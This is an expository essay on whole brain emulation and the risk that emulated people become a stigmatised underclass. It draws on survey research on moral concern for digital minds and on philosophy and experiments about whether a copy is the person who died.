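# How societies might treat emulated people: stigma toward software copies of the dead and the making of an underclass

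## Emulated people and how the question of their treatment arose

An emulated person is a human mind that runs as software, started from a scan of one particular brain. Writers have also called such people uploads, ems or Copies, and have often imagined them as dead people who have returned. The original person has died, or dies during the scan, and a program with the same memories continues to talk, work and ask about the family. No emulated person exists, and nobody has yet emulated even a mouse, but people have argued for decades about how a society would treat emulated people. The main worry is that they would form an underclass, denied human standing despite having human minds.

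### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2013) divides the work into three steps: scanning the brain's structure, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. The builders would not need to understand how the brain thinks. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she knows the language it is written in.

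Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many synapses (the contact points through which one neuron influences the next).

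A connectome leaves out a lot, including how strong each connection is and how easily each neuron fires. Modellers can fit those missing values if they also have recordings of the neurons at work in the living brain. A well-preserved brain can still be mapped after death, but its activity can no longer be recorded, so modellers would have to work out from structure alone how each neuron behaved. Zanichelli and colleagues count this among the field's unsolved problems. If it stays hard, a person emulated long after death might be a poorer likeness than someone whose brain activity was recorded in life.

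The model represents each neuron as a set of equations. The simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming current, loses some of it over time, fires when the total crosses a threshold and then resets to its resting level. More detailed versions track the ion channels in the cell membrane and let synapses grow stronger or weaker with use. An emulated person would presumably need synapses that change to remember a new colleague's name for long. How much more detail an emulation would need is an open question. Hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia and the brain's many small signalling molecules may all matter, or only some of them may.

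Running the model means connecting it to senses and to a body, real or virtual. Hanson thought that an emulation without this connection would probably go mad or try to kill itself, but that even crude eyes and fingers might be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics. Once running, emulated people are in an odd social position, because whoever controls the computer can pause the program, save it or change its speed without asking them. The controller can also start a second copy without asking, which creates two people with the same past.

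### Two things people mistake for emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches what a system does by any means, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain behind it. If asked about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, the model will most likely make one up, while a true emulation would recall the memory or find that it was gone.

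People build chatbots and avatars that imitate the dead from a dead person's messages, voice or photographs. Like a diary, such an imitation draws on what the person recorded and does not copy the brain. AI systems such as ChatGPT learned from the writing of a great many people and are not copies of any of them. They have no original (the biological person whose brain was scanned), no connection to a particular death and no relatives. The term "digital mind" is useful for referring to any software that has, or seems to have, mental faculties, but the systems it covers may have little in common.

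The distinction matters because an objection that works in one case can fail in another. A widow may complain that a chatbot puts words into her husband's mouth. That complaint has less force against a faithful emulation, because its words would come from the same memories and habits that produced his, though she would then face the harder question of whether the emulation is her husband. Similarly, someone might give ChatGPT's interests no weight because it learned to talk about pain only from other people's descriptions. They would need another argument to dismiss the interests of an emulated person who remembers breaking an arm. Research on attitudes to chatbots therefore applies only partly to emulated people, and probably applies best where it concerns first impressions.

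### How far the work has come

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. Researchers have already run greatly simplified networks of nearly human size, but they lack the data to make such a network resemble any particular person. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first roundworm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that a full mouse map would take about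 five years and $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate of as much as 17 years and at least $7 billion. The same essay and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both place a human emulation a few decades off. Contributors to the 2025 report made both forecasts, so the two count as roughly one opinion.

The boldest claims concern the fruit fly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Some journalists wrote of uploaded consciousness. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the underlying 2024 model took only the wiring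 and the number of contacts from the map, which covers 139,255 neurons, and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. When experimenters tested the model's predictions on live flies, some held and some failed. By September hobbyists had connected a newer map, of a male fly, to video games. Patrick Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no working loop from the senses to movement, and the Beat Saber one could play only a single track.

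### From survival to status: 1988 to 2016

The early literature took the viewpoint of the person being copied. In *After Life*, an essay adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagined a robot surgeon who copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer layer by layer and removes each layer once its replacement works. The essay doesn't discuss rights, but it does touch on status, using the phrase "human chauvinists" for people who would rank a superhuman made of protein above a better-built robot.

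In his 1994 essay, Hanson warned that it would be especially unwise to treat uploads as property or slaves, or to banish them to space or the sea, because groups that revolt tend to be those that society has isolated. He added in a footnote that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients (people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of reviving them), if permission to dissect and experiment on brains were easier to get for them than for living people.

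In the same year, Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) depicted emulated people, called Copies, who are not legally human. A Copy therefore cannot, strictly speaking, commit suicide, and it has an exit button only because technical software standards require one. About 98 per cent of Copies are made from people who are very old or terminally ill. How they live depends on what they can pay for, and the poorer ones end up in "slow clubs" where time passes very slowly, as Ross Farnell notes in *Attempting Immortality* (2000).

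Sandberg brought the matter into academic ethics twenty years later. His paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) presented the treatment of emulations as a problem for the people building them now, starting with virtual animals, whose treatment he proposed to judge by analogy. The publisher's press release, Cision's *Can software suffer?*, lists some of the questions he raised about humans, including when it is acceptable to "kill" or "revive" an emulation and what legal standing several parallel ones would have. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said that if whole brain emulation is possible, "it seems plausible that an emulation could have a mind and moral rights". Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, then described a society in which faster emulated minds rank above slower ones and biological humans receive gratitude but not respect.

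These writers disagree about who would be emulated. Egan's Copies are mostly dying rich people who buy survival, while Hanson's emulated people are workers whom the market selects because they do good work for low pay. People would presumably feel a different kind of hostility toward a dead millionaire on a server than toward a cheap rival for their own job. It is also unclear which group would end up at the bottom, since in *The Age of Em* emulated people run the economy and biological humans live comfortably at its margin. All of these works rely on reasoning or invention, because no emulated people exist yet and nobody can observe how others treat them.

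### What stigma means

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described stigma as an attribute that deeply discredits a person in the eyes of others, and he stressed that an attribute discredits only where people hold a stereotype about it. He also distinguished people whose attribute is visible from those who can hide it and must manage the secret. An emulated person who works by text or voice could often pass as biological, at least until a rule forced her to disclose that she was emulated.

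Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, in *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001), shifted attention from the stigmatized person to the people who stigmatize them. On their account, stigma exists when labelling, stereotyping, separation, and status loss with discrimination occur together where power is unequal. Suppose a bookkeeper dies at sixty-eight, and an emulated person made from her scan keeps the accounts of a shipping firm.

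- Labelling: when she joins the morning call, a grey mark appears beside her name and beside nobody else's.
- Stereotyping: a client sees the mark, supposes that she feels nothing and that anybody could have tampered with her, and asks for a human to check the figures.
- Separation: at noon her colleagues move to a channel that they call the people's room, and nobody invites her.
- Status loss and discrimination: she has lost her old title and earns a third of what the firm paid her predecessor, who was herself.
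- Power: the firm rents the computer she runs on, and it can pause her if she complains.

Stigma also depends on power, which is easy to overlook. Link and Phelan note that patients in a psychiatric programme may label the staff "pill pushers", think them cold and avoid them, but the staff do not become a stigmatised group because the patients cannot deprive them of jobs, homes or respect. The emulated bookkeeper who calls her human colleagues "meat" has just as little effect. If emulated people held most of the money and positions of power, the same insult could do real harm, so forecasting stigma requires forecasting who will control the hardware and the law.

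### What an underclass is

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal introduced "underclass" to American debate in *Challenge to Affluence* (1963), where he used it for people whom economic change had left without work and with little prospect of it. In the 1970s and 1980s journalists applied the word instead to conduct such as crime, drug use and long reliance on welfare, mostly with poor Black residents of large cities in mind. William Julius Wilson, in *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987), kept the word but attributed the condition to social isolation and the loss of industrial jobs, and within a few years he had come to prefer "ghetto poor". Herbert Gans objected to the term altogether, arguing that it lumps together people with little in common and brands them as undeserving. The dispute is over whether the word describes people's position in society or expresses a judgment of their character.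 A term that expresses such a judgment is itself labelling in Link and Phelan's sense.

An underclass here means a group that lasting barriers to income, rights and membership hold at the bottom of a society, whatever its members are like. Low pay or dislike alone is not enough. Egan's wealthy Copy lacks legal standing but has money and lawyers. A badly paid emulated worker who can sue, vote and change employers may have a hard life, but does not face the barriers that make an underclass. The word "lasting" is also harder to apply to emulated people. Sociologists commonly ask whether the children of a disadvantaged group move up. An emulated person might have no children and no natural death, in which case one individual could stay in the same low position for centuries and this test would not apply.

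### The evidence there is

With no emulated person to observe, any forecast of their treatment rests on indirect evidence, and each kind has its own chief weakness.

- Researchers have surveyed people about mind uploading (the act of scanning a brain and starting an emulation of it) and about the concern that digital minds deserve. The respondents have never met an emulated person, and a kind answer costs them nothing, while kind treatment might cost them wages or taxes.
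- Imitations of the dead are on the market, so reactions to them are reactions to something real, in some cases from people in mourning. But there is no copied brain in the product, and a person who finds a chatbot hollow may be right about the chatbot.
- Economic models have the merit of open assumptions. The assumptions also do most of the work: Hanson usually takes markets to be competitive and regulation to be light, which sets aside many of the laws and campaigns that would shape how emulated people live.
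- Fiction is good at institutions and small humiliations that a questionnaire would miss. Its author chooses the outcome, however, and a novel in which everyone is treated fairly is hard to sell.
- The history of slaves, indentured workers and migrants without citizenship is the only record of what societies have done, as opposed to what people say or imagine. The excluded in that record were living human beings whom nobody could copy, pause or store.

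These sources are less independent than they look in a list. Many survey respondents have probably encountered uploading only in novels and films, so where surveys and fiction agree, we may be counting one source twice. Evidence from history and economics has separate origins, so it should count for more when either agrees with the surveys.

Reactions to real models of brains would be better evidence than most of this, but so far people have reacted only to a model of a fly. Mineault reports that during the fly craze of September 2026, some people turned the virtual fly into a cryptocurrency day trader, others felt uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that the fly was being tortured. It is hard to tell on social media how many of them were joking.

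## Whether people see a mind in a software copy

Mind perception is the judgement that something can think and act, or that it can feel. People judge dogs, babies, companies and chatbots this way, and these judgements strongly affect what they think it is wrong to hurt. Psychologists have measured how people judge robots and programs, and in one American survey a few thousand people answered questions about digital copies of human brains.

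### Agency and experience

Most of this research builds on a 2007 study by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about the characters' mental capacities, such as the ability to feel fear. The answers varied along two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to sense and feel things like hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, which includes self-control, memory and moral judgement. People rated the robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but rated its experience close to a dead person's. An emulated person might remind people of both a machine and a corpse, so they might at first doubt that she feels much. This is an inference from separate ratings of the robot and the dead person, because the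 study included no character who was both.

The two dimensions support different moral judgements. Something with agency can do wrong and deserve blame, while something with experience can suffer and be wronged by others. A chess program plans better than any human player, but few people would call it cruel to switch the program off mid-game.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured how much perceived experience and perceived agency each affect moral standing. They asked 975 Americans about 26 entities, including 14 real AI systems and others ranging from a plate to an adult human. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of them and answered questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For the AI systems, perceived experience had more than twice the effect of perceived agency on how wrong people thought it would be to harm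 them. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the lowest perceived agency of the AI systems (22) but the highest perceived experience (17) and moral standing (36). Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives other players in the board game Diplomacy, had the highest perceived agency (39) but much lower moral standing than Jennie.

All of these scores are low. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, and they gave every AI system less moral concern than an ant. Adult humans scored 97 for experience and 95 for moral standing. The list didn't include a brain copy, so an emulated person could fall anywhere in the wide gap between the puppy and the human. The study suggests that being good at her job would help her only to a limited extent. A client who admires the emulated bookkeeper's accounts has learned about her agency, but he would need to believe she can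 feel before he minded how the firm treated her.

People are also more willing to blame a machine than to protect it. Participants held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, although they thought it less wrong to harm the car than to harm an ant. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes the same tendency in attitudes to ChatGPT. If this tendency extended to emulated people, they might be held responsible for their mistakes well before anyone thought they were owed anything. But these ratings are of today's machines, and people may be right to give ChatGPT a low score for feelings.

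### Brain copies at the top, avatars at the bottom

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey comes closer to the subject. The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research organisation in New York, runs it with a new sample of American adults each time. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three samples: 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, and 1,099 who answered supplementary questions later in 2023. The researchers recruited from commercial panels to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, income and education, then weighted the answers to correct remaining imbalances. The margin of error is about three percentage points.

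One question asked people how much moral concern they thought they should show for eleven kinds of robot or AI, on a scale from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern"). The 2023 averages were as follows.

| Kind of being | Average concern |
|---|---|
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.43 |
| Human-like companion robots | 3.34 |
| Human-like retail robots | 3.11 |
| Animal-like companion robots | 3.10 |
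| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.07 |
| AI personal assistants | 3.02 |
| Complex language algorithms | 2.90 |
| Machine-like factory robots | 2.78 |
| Machine-like cleaning robots | 2.66 |
| Virtual avatars | 2.63 |
| AI video game characters | 2.46 |

Brain copies ranked first, but their lead over companion robots is small, and their score of 3.43 is not far above the middle of the scale. The gap between brain copies and avatars matters more here because an emulated person fits both descriptions. She runs from a brain scan, and the people who deal with her may see only a face on a screen. The gap between the two scores is 0.80 points, a fifth of the scale and far more than sampling error could produce. It therefore seems likely that presentation could decide how people respond to her, and that whoever describes her would have some power over how much people care. This is an inference,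 because AIMS never applied both descriptions to the same being and so did not test which would matter more.

It is also unclear what respondents pictured. Anthis and colleagues left the eleven kinds unexplained on purpose, to keep the survey short and to avoid steering people with their own wording. An "exact digital copy" of a brain could be a person who talks and remembers, or it could be a very detailed medical scan on a hard disk. The question did not mention whether the original was dead or whether the copy had a job. Respondents did see a general definition of "robots/AIs" that included virtual copies of human brains, so every AIMS answer formally covers emulated people. Few respondents can have had them in mind while answering questions about robots. (The survey has separate items on mind uploading.)

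### Respect, rights and forced labour

Fewer people support legal protections for sentient AIs than think they deserve respect. In 2023, 71.1 per cent agreed that sentient AIs, meaning AIs that can be happy or suffer, deserve respect, but only 37.7 per cent supported granting them legal rights. Support was 47.9 per cent for a global ban on using them for labour without their consent and 49.2 per cent for a similar ban on medical experiments. These figures count "somewhat agree" as agreement and leave out anyone who chose "no opinion". On average, people leaned slightly towards expecting sentient AIs to be exploited for their labour (3.23 on a five-point scale).

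The answers on damage and reprogramming are probably the most worrying for an emulated person. About 65 per cent thought it wrong to damage a sentient AI physically without its consent, but only 45 per cent thought it wrong to reprogram one. The public seems to rank these harms in a way that suits robots, but an emulated person has no body to damage, and reprogramming could remove her memories or her dislike of the work. If people ranked harms to emulated people the same way, they would object less to reprogramming than to physical damage, even though reprogramming is the worst thing an owner could do.

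Describing AIs as sentient raises support for their legal rights less than one might expect. Support was 26.8 per cent when the supplementary survey asked about AIs in general and 37.7 per cent for sentient AIs, though the two figures come from different samples. A majority still opposed rights for sentient AIs, which by definition can suffer. Some of those respondents may not have accepted the definition. Nearly a quarter of the main sample said that AI could never be sentient, and another 38 per cent were unsure.

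The third main wave, in November and December 2024, put the same questions to the usual representative panel, now of 1,099 people, and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that average moral concern was 2.94 in the panel and 2.51 on Prolific. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66 per cent in the panel and 57 per cent on Prolific. The Prolific users cared less about machines even though they were more liberal, less religious and far more likely to have talked with an AI, traits that one might expect to go with greater concern. The measured demographic differences explained only 4.3 per cent of the gap in concern.

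This matters for the rest of the evidence because psychologists run many of their experiments on Prolific, including the study of 26 entities. Those experiments may understate how much concern the general public would express. They are a more reliable guide to which features raise or lower that concern, though the gap between Prolific participants and the public may not be the same for every feature. The institute also ran a main wave and a supplement in 2025. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions both but gives no results, so the late 2024 figures are the latest in this series.

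### What makes a being seem wrong to harm

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) measured how individual features of an artificial being affect people's moral concern for it, which average concern for a type of being does not show. It used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research. Each of 1,163 Americans compared 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose the one in each pair that it would be more wrong to harm. Each person saw seven of eleven possible features, and the computer set the level of each feature at random, so if people choose beings with a human-like body more often than beings with no body, the body must be the reason. The effect of a feature is the difference it makes, in percentage points, to the chance that people choose a being.

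| Feature | Compared with | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgement to a great extent | Not at all | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | +17.6 |
| Human-like physical body | No body | +15.9 |
| Avoids damage to a great extent | Not at all | +12.2 |
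| Uses human language to a great extent | Not at all | +11.3 |
| Acts autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | +10.6 |
| Runs a complex program to a great extent | Not at all | +9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | +8.4 |
| Works for a business | Social companionship | −9.9 |

An emulated person could have most of these features, since her conscience and temper would carry over from the scan, but she may well lack a body. A robot-like body would recover little of that loss because it added only 6.6 points, and the experiment did not include a virtual body. If she works for a company, the last comparison also counts against her. A firm that wanted its staff to feel at ease about her could change only the interface, reducing her to lines of text and filtering out any sign of distress. Her mind would be unchanged, but she would lose the 22.1 points for expressing emotion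 and the 15.9 for a body, about 38 in all if the two add up. The experiment estimated averages over many invented beings, so that sum is only a rough guide.

Four of the five strongest features concern how the being treats people. Ladak and colleagues suggest that humans see AI as a threat and show it concern only if it means well. If so, an emulated person's standing would depend on how she treats others, whereas humans keep all their rights even when they are rude.

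Participants chose only between two artificial beings, so the results rank the beings but don't show whether people thought harming either one was seriously wrong. Participants might also have taken "harm" to mean only physical damage, which can happen to a robot but not to a program. The researchers asked 20 new participants how they understood the word, and most took it to cover both physical and psychological damage. Almost half of the 20 said they had chosen the being whose features made it seem more human.

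### The same face with a different label

Experiments by marketing researchers at Harvard, Alberta and Columbia suggest that giving a robot a perfect human body does little to make people see a mind in it. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues showed people a photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy, telling some that she was human and others that she was an advanced robot. Participants rated her on a scale from 0 to 10 for having consciousness and a soul. She averaged 8.60 among participants told she was human and 1.68 among those told she was a robot. Erica, a real robot that looks nearly but not fully human, averaged 0.90, so a perfect likeness added less than a point.

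In another experiment, the researchers described the robots as "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", and participants still denied them consciousness, empathy and a soul. Their answers correlated with whether they thought of the robot as a living organism. In interviews, people gave biology as the main reason to prefer humans, and said that robots lacked a soul or the ability to find meaning in anything. In a separate survey, people named much the same qualities as hard to observe. An emulated person could pass any test of memory or skill and still be judged to lack a quality that nobody knows how to check for.

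Passing as human for a while did not help either. Some participants rated a shop assistant as a human, then learned that she was a robot. Their final ratings were as low as those of people who had known from the start. Two days earlier, the researchers had also measured how strongly each participant believed that robots count for less than humans. About a third scored low, and these people treated a robot and a human alike if they knew from the start which was which. But even they rated the robot lower when they found out later, perhaps because they felt deceived. This suggests that if the emulated bookkeeper hides what she is and is discovered, she might lose the goodwill of people who would otherwise have accepted her.

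Arguments can change people's opinions about machine minds. In one experiment, people who watched a video of a professor arguing that robots could have minds like ours rated the possibility of such minds at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 3.02 for people who saw the opposite argument. They also felt more comfortable about robots in shops and restaurants. But people can also become less willing to see a mind in something they benefit from using. When the researchers described robots that die doing dangerous work, people became less willing to believe that robots understand harm, and their moral concern fell. Psychologists have similarly found that people credit an animal with less capacity to suffer once they think of it as food. Exploiting an emulated person's work might therefore lead an owner or customer to doubt that she has a mind, and better evidence about her feelings might not be enough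 to change his view.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to emulated people. The experiments mostly measured how comfortable people would be as customers, which is very different from whether they would let someone be enslaved. The imagined robots were also made in a factory and had no past, whereas an emulated person was a living organism for the whole of her original's life, if people accept that she is the same person. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, gives another reason to expect people to believe in digital minds, which is that they can argue their case in human language, as animals cannot. The median expert thought that ten years after the first digital mind, 60 per cent of citizens would believe digital minds exist, which would still leave a large minority of 40 per cent who did not.

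### Substratism

Some people give a being less moral weight simply because it is not made of living tissue. Researchers call this substratism, by analogy with racism and speciesism. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) measured it by asking 283 Americans on Prolific to rate six statements, such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their answers were consistent across the six statements (a reliability of .89, where 1 is perfect), so the statements seem to measure a single attitude.

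Substratism was the best single predictor of moral exclusion, the view that fairness does not apply to artificial beings. Its standardised coefficient was .48, so people one standard deviation higher in substratism were about half a standard deviation higher in exclusion. Science fiction fans, people who saw no firm boundary between humanity, nature and technology, and people who felt warmly towards AI scored lower on exclusion. But part of the link between substratism and exclusion is nearly true by definition, because someone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less has almost answered the question about fairness.

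It is less clear what makes people substratist. One possible cause is a general preference for hierarchy, which psychologists call social dominance orientation and which correlates with both racism and speciesism. Its correlation with substratism was only .16, but few people in this rather liberal sample favoured hierarchy, which may have hidden a stronger link. If the link really is weak, people who oppose other forms of prejudice could still hold this one. The interviews by De Freitas and colleagues suggest a different cause, the belief that living things have a hidden essence that no machine can copy.

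The scale also mixes two positions. Some people give software no moral weight because they think it cannot feel, and would change their minds if shown that it could. Others would give it less weight even then. Both groups might agree with every statement on the scale, but only the second is prejudiced in the strict sense. The first group's belief conflicts with the view that minds do not depend on a particular material, which *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes as prevailing in philosophy and psychology. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) accepts that material might matter but finds the timing suspicious, since people rarely mention material until a machine's behaviour starts to suggest that it has interests. A sceptic can reply that there was no reason to raise it sooner, because a calculator's answers are right whether or not it feels anything.

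### Who asked, and what the answers cost

All of these questions were hypothetical. Pauketat and Anthis came closest to testing whether people would pay to act on their concern. They gave participants a two-dollar bonus and the chance to donate some of it to organisations that reduce nonhuman suffering. The average gift was 29 cents, and people who said they would campaign for AI rights did not give reliably more than others. This is weak evidence of hypocrisy, since most of the donated money went to animal charities and a diet that avoids animal products was the best predictor of giving. But it does show that a stated willingness to campaign is a poor guide to what people will pay for.

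Wording also affects the answers. When AIMS asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, 10 per cent said it would never happen, but when it asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with "not sure" as an option, 24 per cent said no. Opinions that shift this much with the wording are probably not deeply held, and the first scandal or famous emulated person could change them quickly.

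AIMS, the conjoint experiment, the 26-entity study and the substratism scale all have authors from the Sentience Institute, which hopes to see moral concern widen. The institute registers its methods in advance and publishes its data, and its comparison with Prolific cast doubt on some of its own earlier samples. It probably influences the results more through its choice of questions. Many AIMS items are statements in favour of protecting AI, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, so the true level of support may be lower. Scholars in the wider field also tend to favour moral concern for AI. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, scored their support at 3.8 out of 5 on average, though its search missed Joanna Bryson's well-known article "Robots Should Be Slaves" because she used different terms. The marketing researchers,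 who worked independently of the institute, found a stronger refusal to see a mind, which is some reason to treat the AIMS figures as the optimistic end of the range.

The AIMS and Sentience Institute samples are also American. De Freitas and colleagues note that people in cultures influenced by Shinto more readily see souls in objects, so brain copies and avatars might rank differently in Japan.

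## Whether people take a copy to be the person who died

Someone may accept that an emulated person thinks and feels but still deny that she is the person who died. Suppose that Tomas, a surveyor, dies owing a bank money for his van, and a company starts a copy of him from a scan. The copy asks for Tomas's wife, Ines. Ines, the bank and his employer could each give one of four answers about who the copy is.

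| The copy is | For the widow | For the creditor | For the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | Her husband is back | He still owes the money | His post, seniority and pension continue |
| A new person with inherited memories | A stranger who knows her very well | The newcomer owes nothing | A new hire with long experience and no seniority |
| A replica | A likeness, comforting or offensive | There is no debtor, though the replica may be worth money | A substitute for Tomas, which another replica could replace |
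| A recording | Something like his letters | Possible evidence of what Tomas agreed to | A store of his know-how |

If the copy counts as Tomas, the bank can collect his debts from it, but his employer also owes it his pension. Courts would have to settle the marriage and the estate, but family and colleagues would form a view long before that. A society could also give different answers for different purposes, which might leave the copy responsible for Tomas's debts but without his marriage or his job.

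A person can also survive without remaining strictly identical, as *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) points out. A middle-aged man is not strictly identical to the child he was, yet nobody thinks the child died. Ines could likewise find the copy different from Tomas and still believe that Tomas survived.

### One copy and two in philosophy

On the bodily account, a person is a living organism and stops existing when the organism dies. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics applies this to a dying man who uploads his consciousness. If he is an organism, he dies of his illness, even if the software thinks as he did. Making a second copy of Tomas makes no difference on this account, because the first copy was never Tomas.

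On the psychological account, a person continues where his memories, intentions and character continue. A single faithful copy of a dead man, Tomas, would then be Tomas, but two copies could not both be him. If they were, they would be the same person as each other, and they can't be, because one can be asleep while the other is awake.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used this problem against the psychological account. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* retells his example, in which a man named Charles has memories that all fit the life of Guy Fawkes. Williams added that Charles's brother Robert might wake up with the same memories. They could not both be Fawkes, so memory alone could not make Charles Fawkes.

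Defenders of the psychological account have several replies. Some add a rule that a person survives only if he has one successor. Under that rule, the first copy would stop being Tomas when a technician started the second, even if this happened somewhere the first copy had never heard of. Robert Nozick held that the original continues as whichever successor most closely continues him, provided there is no tie. The Carboncopies essay *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends branching identity, the view that one person can continue along two branches that then diverge.

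Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we have reason to care about the continuation of our psychology, not about identity itself. One person's psychology can continue in two successors, even though that person cannot be identical to both. Tomas could therefore regard having two copies as about as good as ordinary survival. This might console him before he dies, but it is less use to Ines, who would face two men with equal claims on her.

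In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey of 1,785 philosophers from late 2020. When asked whether a traveller would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them out of new matter, 35.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 40.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards death. Philosophers may well be more doubtful about surviving as software, because the teletransported traveller still has a living brain and an emulated person would not.

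In the same survey, 43.7 per cent favoured the psychological account of identity, so at least some of its supporters did not count even teletransportation as survival. Those who did could still deny that a person survives uploading if they doubt that software would be conscious.

### Experiments on duplicated people

Other people are readier to accept a duplicate, at least in some stories. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), told 100 Americans about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus and Derek's wife hugs him; 86 per cent of readers said Derek had hugged his wife. In the other, a second figure also steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother. Seventy per cent of those readers said Derek had hugged both women, but only 56 per cent ticked both planets when asked where he was.

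The researchers got similar results in versions where surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies (73 per cent) and where the two figures spend a second, an hour or a week apart (80 per cent overall). In the versions with time apart, however, each figure fetches a piece of clothing and steps back into the machine. Parfit had observed that we are more inclined to speak of one person when a divided mind is soon reunited, and two copies of Tomas would not be reunited.

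De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, found a very different pattern when they asked people about themselves. Participants imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of their body and brain, then said who "you" were at the end. When the original was still alive and the story described the copy from the outside, 87 per cent chose the original and 13 per cent chose both. When the scientists killed the original, only 11 per cent chose the copy and 13 per cent chose both.

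More participants identified with the copy when the story described waking up as the copy and feeling that they had been in the old body a moment before. With the original dead, 29 per cent now chose the copy and 32 per cent chose both, so the share who identified at least partly with the copy rose from 24 to 61 per cent. The copy was equally perfect in both stories. An emulated person who can describe waking up might persuade people in the same way, though these participants were judging their own identity and not someone else's.

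The gap between Weaver and Turri's 86 per cent and the 24 per cent here probably has several causes. In Weaver and Turri's story, Derek goes on a trip and his wife is glad to see him, while the other story includes a killing and uses the word "copy" throughout. The warm greeting doesn't fully explain the gap, because 78 per cent still accepted two Dereks in a version without it. If wording matters this much, a company that offers to bring Tomas home and a newspaper that writes about "the Tomas copy" will push the public towards different answers.

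Doubts about copied minds appear early in life. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster. Most of the children thought the second hamster had the first one's physical traits, such as its broken tooth, but about half thought it would not share its memories, according to Scientific American. When the experimenters introduced the original by name, about 70 per cent doubted that its mental traits had carried over. Hood suspects that a name makes the animal seem more human and unique. Adults might be even more reluctant to accept a copy of a dead husband, who has a name and much else that makes him unique, though a study of children and hamsters is weak evidence for this.

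Character seems to matter more than memory when people judge whether someone is still the same person. The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols found in 2014 that people see someone as more of a different person after a change in honesty or empathy than after a loss of memories. Researchers connect this with belief in a "true self", a morally good core that makes someone who they really are. However, *One—But Not the Same* points out that "same person" is ambiguous: a wife who says her husband is not the man she married usually means that he has changed, not that he is literally someone else.

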